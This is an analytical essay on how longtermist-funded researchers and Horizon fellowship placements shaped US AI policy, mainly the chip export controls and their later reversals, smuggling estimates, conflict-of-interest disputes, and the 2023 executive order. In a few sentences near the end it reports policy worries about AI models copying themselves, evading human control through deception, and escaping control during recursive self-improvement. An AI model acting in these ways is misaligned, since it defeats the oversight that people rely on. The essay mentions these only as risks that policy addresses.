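The socialist magazine Jacobin has charged that longtermists drove a new cold war between the United States and China. This charge and the arguments of the strategy's admirers both depend on the claim that a small, well-placed group changed American policy, though the two sides disagree about whether the change was good.

The charge is partly fair. People from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had launched, did hold the relevant posts, and CSET's researchers were open about their aim. Khan and Flynn wrote that their equipment controls would effectively end China's hope of competing in advanced chip production for the foreseeable future. Their offer to keep selling chips for peaceful uses would hardly have reassured a Chinese official who read that. Danzig's warning about confusing superiority with security applies to their proposal as well as to the rule.

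The charge is weak in claiming that longtermists "drove" the policy. The tariffs, the Huawei campaign and the pressure on the Dutch all came from an administration with no particular interest in longtermism, and both parties in Congress were already hostile to Chinese technology companies. The charge is weakest on the limits on chip sales to China, which did most to make the rule notorious. Under the recommendations that longtermists at CSET published, Nvidia would have kept its ordinary Chinese customers.

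A link to Open Philanthropy does not show that someone acted for longtermist reasons. Few of its AI governance grantees seem to have shared that outlook, and Chhabra could have supported the controls for the same reasons as any other official worried about the Chinese military. In their Brookings paper, Khan and Flynn base their argument on weapons, surveillance and human rights, and a reader could accept it without caring about the far future.

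Still, the critics are right that supporters who claim the benefits must also count the harms. The Wire China says the controls turned a trade war into an all-out battle for technological supremacy and set off a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted American access to critical minerals and rare earths. If the prepared people brought the rule forward by a year, they also brought forward some of that retaliation. Muehlhauser had worried about this kind of uncertainty over whether the net effect is good or bad. For this rule, the answer depends partly on smuggling, Chinese progress and how much of the policy survived under Trump.

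### Existence, timing and content

The people who had prepared deserve little credit for the existence of chip controls. The Trump administration had already restricted SMIC and Huawei, and Congress wanted more restrictions. Without Khan or Chhabra, the United States would very probably have tightened its controls on Chinese chipmaking within a few years anyway. A general restriction on AI chips is less certain, because earlier measures had mostly targeted particular companies, supercomputers and equipment. But once ChatGPT had shown what these chips could do, restricting them would have been an obvious next step.

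Timing is where they could have made a larger difference, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much it might matter. Suppose that without them the chip restrictions would have come a year later. At $400 million a quarter, Nvidia would have made the following sales in the meantime:

$$4 \times \$400 \text{ million} = \$1.6 \text{ billion}$$

That is a lot of computing power, but the true difference would have been smaller because Chinese customers could buy the A800 and H800 for most of that year. The delay is also an assumption, and the public evidence does not show whether it should be a year, a month or zero. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of starting earlier. Commerce found the flaw in its test and had a stronger version in place by November 2023, when demand for AI chips was growing quickly.

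CSET's apparent influence on the content of the controls varies by clause. The equipment controls and the restriction on US persons follow the reasoning in CSET's papers, but also what happened to Jinhua and SMIC, so the papers probably deserve at most part of the credit. The measures against named companies offered no such close precedent for a test based on how fast a chip can do AI calculations, and Khan's expertise makes it plausible that he contributed to it. The nationwide chip ban cannot be credited to CSET's published advice, whatever its former researchers may have argued after joining the government.

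That is a respectable result for a few salaries and some research papers, and it resembles the Nunn-Lugar case, where the main gain was probably also speed. But officials in 2022 wanted to stay ahead of China, so nobody had to persuade them that advanced AI might itself be dangerous. The rule is therefore not evidence that the people who had prepared could have persuaded them of that.

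## What became of the chip controls

The Biden officials behind the chip controls left office in January 2025. Their successors dropped a planned worldwide extension of the policy, let Nvidia sell China a chip far above the 2022 limit, and then tightened the rules again in November 2026. By early December, Congress was close to writing part of the policy into law. The best case for crediting the people who had prepared for government work is that they made the controls happen sooner, which matters little if the controls did not work or did not last.

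### Chinese chipmaking since 2022

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, worked on export controls in Biden's White House and earlier for the national AI commission on which Matheny sat. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that the controls on chipmaking equipment were working, but "not well enough". In 2019 China's best processor factories were two generations behind the world leaders. By late 2025, he said, they were three behind, or five counting only the chips they could make in whatever quantity they wanted. They could not make anything better than 7-nanometre chips at scale.

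That is a real slowdown, but the 2022 rule was meant to stop China at the 16/14-nanometre generation, well before 7 nanometres. McGuire attributed much of the shortfall to the Netherlands and Japan, which joined the controls later and never fully matched them. In 2024 China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the second most advanced kind, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Dutch and Japanese companies still service equipment in factories that American technicians have had to leave. Khan and Flynn had assumed in their calculation that foreign repairs would stop, so that part of their plan was never tested.

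McGuire was asking for tighter controls, so one would expect him to say "working, with gaps", but other estimates support that view. Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, expects Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even assuming that Huawei's output would rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027.

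SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks China can make far more. It conservatively estimates that the chipmaker SMIC will raise its capacity at 7 nanometres and below from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. SMIC could then make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it made nothing else. The two views are compatible for now, because AI processors are unusable without memory. But if Chinese memory makers catch up, the low estimates could soon be out of date.

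### Smuggled, rented and legal chips

China has far more computing power than its own factories could have supplied. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that this leaves out differences in memory and software. One ChinaTalk analyst added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and foreign cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI companies seem to need, came to 2.8 million, though its author warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

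Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic total of roughly 1.2 million, so at the median the smuggled share is

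$$\frac{660{,}000}{1{,}200{,}000 + 660{,}000} \approx 35\%$$

The same calculation gives 19% at the low end of Epoch's range and 57% at the high end, so it is unclear how badly the controls have leaked. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

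Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which the rules largely allowed until November 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

In the early years, ordinary trade probably mattered more than either. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, five times Huawei's reported output of its main AI chip. Most of the Nvidia chips were versions the company had weakened to stay within the limits.

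Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how easily a buyer could get around even the improved rules. About three weeks after Commerce closed the foreign-subsidiary loophole in October 2023, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire recounts this in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), citing the *New York Times*. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. According to Grunewald, it went on to spend $4.6 billion or more on Nvidia servers, which it rented to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed also helped smuggle chips into China, and it denies wrongdoing.

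Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first such admission. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he gave no clear answer. McGuire thought the scale of the diversion was the most important thing the hearings could have established.

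### How far behind Chinese AI is

A country can be short of chips and still build good models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed cited both export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, so the controls may account for only part of that gap. A nine-month lead could be valuable when AI is improving this fast, but it is much smaller than Huawei's 4% would suggest, partly because Chinese developers have had so many foreign chips.

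Critics such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that the controls deprive American chipmakers of sales that would fund research, and that they give Chinese rivals a market. Khan and Flynn had given a similar warning. The market figures fit the argument. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, and a forecast that domestic suppliers would take about half of the high-end market in 2026.

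Defenders reply that extra orders do little for Huawei while the equipment controls keep its factories at 7 nanometres. Their argument is stronger on current output, because Huawei is still tiny beside Nvidia even though its sales have grown. But the critics are worried about the longer run, and it will take years to see whether the extra revenue helps Chinese companies solve their equipment problem. It is also hard to say how much of the shift to Chinese chips the controls caused, because Beijing has been pushing its companies to buy them.

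### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and licensed chip sales worldwide. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.
- April 2025: The Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to fit under the 2023 limits. In July it changed its mind, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.
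- May 2025: Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, amid protests from the industry and allied governments.
- November 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that had extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates.
- January 2026: Commerce moved the H200, a far stronger Nvidia chip, from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review.
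- November 2026: Commerce began requiring licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for most advanced chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

The H200 decision was the largest retreat. The chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which under Commerce's formula gives a score of

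$$989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

or 3.3 times the 2022 limit of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with scores of up to 21,000, on several conditions. A company could ship to China no more than half as many of a chip as it had shipped to American customers, for example, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. Sales to Chinese companies' data centres outside China still faced a presumption of refusal. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the change followed a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

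Licensing H200 sales to China had less effect than either side expected, because Beijing restricted imports of the chip to reduce its dependence on American technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so if that figure is right, the stockpile has nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch's median estimate.

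The November 2026 rule, by contrast, applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with computing power with a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that they had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself.

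A president can change course this often because export controls require so little procedure. Commerce put the January 2026 rule into force the day it was published, without advance notice or public comment, as the 2018 export control law allows. Biden's officials had relied on the same freedom in 2022. This freedom suits a strategy of placing a few experts close to decision-makers, since they can get a complicated rule adopted without winning a vote, but it also lets their successors undo the rule in the same way.

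### Who defended the controls

McGuire is the clearest example of a former official who kept arguing for the policy. Tarun Chhabra, formerly of CSET and the National Security Council, went to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for stronger controls in January 2025. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to want them short of chips. Researchers at Epoch and elsewhere supplied the smuggling estimates. These were a useful return on the money spent on expertise, though it is unclear how much lawmakers relied on them.

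Only Congress had the power to stop a determined White House. At a hearing in July 2026, Republicans and Democrats both attacked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that Commerce had not added a Chinese company to its restricted list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, was furious about guidance that seemed to let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In September, Senate Democrats including Schumer and Elizabeth Warren held a news conference to press Trump during Xi's visit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

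### Did Congress keep the controls alive?

Much of the policy survived. The equipment controls and the restrictions on SMIC and Huawei stayed in place. The administration moved to allow exports of the H200 but not of Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Strong support for the controls in both parties may well have made larger concessions too difficult politically.

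But until December 2026 that support had not produced a law that could bind the president on chip sales. In 2025 lawmakers tried to add the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia, with White House backing, led a lobbying effort that got it removed, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The H200 decision, the largest reversal, followed within weeks. Congress may have limited how far Trump went, but it could not prevent that decision.

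Lawmakers tried again in 2026 with three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips. The MATCH Act, aimed at the gap McGuire had complained about, would push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that all three moved towards inclusion in the defence bill in July, over Beijing's objections. By September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to strip or soften them.

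The lobbying might have succeeded a second time, but in November news broke that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes many Republicans coming to support tighter controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, approved adding the bills to the defence package the week Huang testified. The House text of 8 December includes all three, though *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes McGuire as saying that the MATCH Act is softer than the original. The House had not yet voted, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days.

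This is close to Kingdon's policy window, and it supports the argument for preparing early, since the bills existed before the scandal broke. The policy also relied heavily on allies whose reasons differed from the funders'. "Profit will never come before patriotism," Scott said at the hearing, and nearly everyone who defended the controls in Congress spoke about China, smuggling or the military. The funders had not built that constituency, which has no particular reason to support rules on how American companies develop AI.

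However, one idea from the AI safety field, recursive self-improvement, has entered the debate over the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats this process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as central to the debate. Safety researchers had worried for years that people might lose control of it, but participants in the chip debate mainly cite it as a reason for the United States to achieve it first.

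## Fellowships that place staff in government

Khan and Chhabra reached the White House through a think tank. Open Philanthropy also funded placement fellowships for people who understood AI or biology but had never worked in policy. These fellowships train people, then pay their salaries while they work for a year or two in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The office gets free help from someone who knows the technology, while fellows gain the government experience that 80,000 Hours was telling its readers to look for.

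### Three programmes

TechCongress, a non-profit, was placing technologists in Congress before Open Philanthropy took up the approach. TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) traces the idea to a 2013 House vote on a cybersecurity bill, when the group's founder, then an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, had to work out how to advise him. The founder told the committee that many people who could help with such questions "simply can't make it through the front door". A ten-month placement starting in June 2021 paid $5,000 a month, according to TechCongress' *Applications are open for the 2021 Congressional Innovation Scholars Program*.

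Open Philanthropy launched its own Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, placing fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks for six or 12 months. Open Philanthropy wrote in the announcement that it wanted more people working where US policy met its "longtermism-motivated work, especially in AI and biosecurity". The application form asked how candidates' interests and plans aligned with the funder's goals, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, and this question later caused trouble.

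Remco Zwetsloot ran the fellowship. He had a doctorate in political science, had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor, and had helped launch CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that when he was recruiting for CSET in 2019, candidates who knew the technology well but had no policy experience were risky to hire, and that it was often easier to take on policy people and teach them the basics of AI. In 2022 he and Joan Gass founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate non-profit that took over the fellowship.

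### From application to desk

Getting a fellow into an office takes most of a year. Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort were due by the end of August 2026, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Candidates answer written questions, give references, do interviews and complete a short paid work test. Fellows then train part-time, mostly online, from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo. After that, they spend a weekend in Washington meeting policy people.

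Matching follows in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer, according to Horizon, and nearly all find a place. They usually start in the summer. From then on, Horizon pays them and the host office assigns their work.

In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. For 2027 the figures are $130,000 and $78,000, and a new senior grade starts at $190,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. Horizon's 2026 AI Rapid Response Fellowship seems to conflict with that aim, since it offered $170,000 to more than $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior people, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*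 (Ogar, 2026). But Horizon wanted experienced people who could be useful from the first day, so turning newcomers into civil servants mattered less for that programme.

Bordelon (2023), in the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, identifies the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these fellowships. But the act is mainly a route into executive agencies, and in Congress the practical limits come from ethics rules. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* says that an office may not contribute to a fellow's stipend, and that a Senate office must register the fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and file a form every quarter. Fellows are also not supposed to do the work of a full-time employee, so TechCongress normally won't send the same office a fellow two years in a row.

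This last rule strengthens the case for fellowships. Someone who takes an ordinary government job displaces another candidate, but a fellow adds to the staff. Without that fellow, the office might have had nobody in the role, or a fellow from another programme.

The rules leave fellows free to do much of what an ordinary aide does. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" as work the fellows would do. A foundation that earmarked money for an outside group to press a senator for a bill would owe tax on it. A fellow can help write the same bill at the senator's request, on a salary made possible by a foundation's grant. This makes placements attractive to funders with money in a foundation, and it also bothered the critics.

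### Money, numbers and who stays

By January 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was training another 35, its largest cohort, according to a job advert, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Cohorts had more than doubled in size since launch, according to the advert, which suggests that the first had at most 17 people. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort, or at least about $170,000 per fellow.

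80,000 Hours had assumed that about one entrant in ten would reach a senior post. At that rate, 115 fellows would eventually produce 11 or 12 senior officials, provided they all went into government and stayed there. Some never will do so, and many work on biotechnology rather than AI.

Horizon has tried to find other donors. The Chronicle listed the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among Horizon's supporters, and its fundraising policy is to refuse money from anyone who seems to want specific policy outcomes. Even so, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

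Horizon says in its call for 2027 that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Its reported figure was 100% when Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommended the organisation to donors. At that point Horizon had placed a little over 50 people. Both percentages count "policy" jobs, which can include think tanks, so the share working for the government must be lower, perhaps much lower.

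They also provide little evidence of Horizon's effect. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the programme has to select people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. Such people might have entered government without the fellowship. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, but it comes from a few people who had reason to be grateful. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers.

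### What fellows are known to have done

The best-documented case comes from a host office. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Bordelon that its AI fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking and also covers AI research. The committee then hired the fellow full-time, which suggests it found the fellow useful, but the aide did not describe any outcome that the fellow had changed.

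Zwetsloot gave the example of a fellow who helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free Covid tests and masks. He said the fellow filled a critical role in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. This is the organisation's account of its own success and doesn't involve AI, but it fits the general argument that agencies are short of capable people.

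Two Horizon fellows worked on export controls, a policy that CSET's alumni had helped to start. One, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes the chip rules, studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. The other, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The Washington Examiner took both descriptions from profiles published by Horizon, and reported that both fellows received offers to stay in government. The profiles do not connect either fellow to a particular rule or bill.

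Horizon's influence is least certain in the case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted one of its fellows. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, the chip bill that Nvidia later got removed from the defence package. While the fellow worked there, Banks's office and Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters together about Nvidia's dealings with China. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Banks could easily have reached his position without the fellow, since many Republicans shared it.

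TechCongress makes larger claims, saying that its fellows worked on the House antitrust subcommittee's report on the big technology companies and on passing the OPEN Government Data Act. These claims are also self-reported, and it is almost impossible for outsiders to tell which congressional aide did what, because aides write in the name of the member they serve.

### The Politico investigation

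By the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with three other senators. All three had a Horizon fellow, Bordelon reported that October, and so did a fourth senator with a plan of his own:

- Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, had an AI fellow who attended Schumer's closed forum on AI in September.
- Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, also had an AI fellow at the forum.
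- Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had a biosecurity fellow. His office said this person had limited involvement in AI policy.
- Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had an AI fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley wanted companies to need a licence to work on advanced AI.

Other current or former fellows were at the House Science Committee, the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments, RAND and CSET. Open Philanthropy had begun recruiting more than a year before ChatGPT, and when the Senate turned to AI, some of the people it had funded were working there.

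The critics in Bordelon's article were alarmed for the same reason. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would waste its "one shot" at the subject before turning to other issues.

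Bordelon showed where the fellows worked, but he did not show that any senator changed priorities because of one. The offices that answered him said that senior staff supervised the fellows or that the senator made the decisions. Senators were also hearing about extinction directly from the heads of the AI companies. A fellow could still plausibly affect which papers an office reads and which experts it invites without anyone outside the office noticing.

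The other charge was that the network helped leading AI firms. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench them. Bordelon reported ties between those companies and the funder, Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

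Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies but not on smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic shares to philanthropy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said publicly that June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". All this makes a plot to enrich Anthropic unlikely, but Raji's point about who could afford a licence holds whatever the funders' motives were.

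### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organisation funding them has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. "That is a conflict of interest," he told Bordelon. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly independent foundation.

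Stretton's rule would exclude many fellowships. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association that presumably has views on the electricity grid, pays its congressional fellows in grid policy a $95,000 stipend, according to its *General Information*. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also fund fellows. Almost any organisation that cares enough about a subject to pay for experts in it will have views on it. Skaggs's demand would be much less restrictive, and the comparison with other programmes does not answer it.

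Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon does not select people for their views on long-term AI dangers or steer fellows towards particular offices. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

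The denial about screening is probably true of Horizon but less convincing for the first cohort. Besides the question on the 2021 application form, Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. By the time he wrote, the passage was no longer on Horizon's page about the programme.

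A programme also doesn't need to screen applicants for their views if the people who apply already hold the views it wants. Effective altruism's main website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "AI safety & policy", and 80,000 Hours recommends fellowships of this kind. But Horizon now recruits well beyond those circles, for example through university careers offices. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows differ widely in their views of effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

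Oliver Habryka had worried in 2022 that placing allies in government was uncooperative towards outsiders. The critics Bordelon quoted were such outsiders, including Raji, who said, "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology."

### The attack from the right

Two years later conservatives took up the story. The Examiner described "a small army of fellows" and repeated Stretton's quotation from Politico. Bordelon's critics had feared that the fellows would protect big AI companies from rules about present harms, but the Examiner's complaint was about export controls, which it presented as an aim that effective altruists share with national security hawks. It also reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recruited some. Those figures make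 it hard to portray Horizon as an arm of the Democratic Party.

In September 2026 the government itself attacked effective altruism. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Pete Hegseth, its secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The attacks had not obviously worked, since a recent poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

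The officials were attacking the movement in general, and the administration does not seem to have stopped Horizon from placing people in agencies. In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for the Rapid Response Fellowship, which only places AI security specialists in executive branch offices, and the 2027 fellowship still has an executive branch track. Its call for applicants mentions alumni working at the Department of War. None of this shows how many fellows the agencies took after January 2025, and the number may have fallen sharply.

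Officials who dislike effective altruism still need people who understand AI, and the administration's own staffing cuts had made outside help more useful. In 2025 Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with advanced degrees into the civil service since 1978, and agencies dismissed hundreds of its fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since begun recruiting young technologists for two years at a time.

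Horizon had also built ties with conservatives. In 2026 it ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. According to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), past participants have gone on to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

### Did keeping quiet help?

Horizon published fellows' names and biographies on its website, where Bordelon found many of the placements. But it did little to publicise its funders, and Politico still called it "little-known" in October 2023. Keeping a low profile probably helped most at the start, when one hostile article might have scared offices away from a programme with fewer than 20 fellows and no track record.

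It is hard to see what Horizon gained from its low profile. TechCongress had placed people openly for years, and offices short of technical staff were glad to have them. The low profile gave Bordelon's article much of its force, because it made ordinary facts about a fellowship read like discoveries. "It's all kind of hidden," Venkatasubramanian said. A missing paragraph on a web page and an unanswered question about money made Horizon look worse than disclosure would have.

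The exposure still hurt Horizon less than one might expect. Its cohorts kept growing, and Republicans kept hosting its fellows. Some offices may have decided against taking a fellow, and some good candidates may not have wanted the label, but neither would appear in Horizon's figures. Publishing the funder's share from the beginning would have met Skaggs's demand with little downside, but it would not have placated Hegseth, who objected to what effective altruists believe.

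## RAND and the 2023 executive order

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave the funders the chance to influence policy that they had been preparing for. Two people who had worked at CSET were well placed to use it. Ben Buchanan was working in the White House, and Jason Matheny had left the White House to run RAND, a think tank that has done research for the US government for 75 years. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models. The order addressed the dangers that worried the funders much more directly than the chip controls had, but it lasted less than 15 months.

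### From hearings to an order

Matheny's proposals became more specific as interest in AI grew. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested to a Senate committee in March that the government consider tracking where AI computing hardware goes and what people use it for. Six weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told another committee that the government could do this with the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under the Act, the government could make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models.

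Meanwhile the White House was negotiating with the companies. Biden's staff called their chief executives to a meeting in May, and in June Buchanan became the president's special adviser on AI. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that they promised to test new models before release, including for whether a model could help people develop weapons, assist hackers or copy itself. They also promised to protect the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, of unreleased models. The White House's announcement, *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, added that an executive order was coming and that Biden would also seek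 bipartisan legislation.

### What companies had to report

Most of the order concerned matters such as discrimination, workers' rights and privacy. The provisions on catastrophic risk are mainly in Section 4 and apply to "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines these as large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such a risk: making it much easier for non-experts to create biological or other weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which is close to the fear that had led people into the field.

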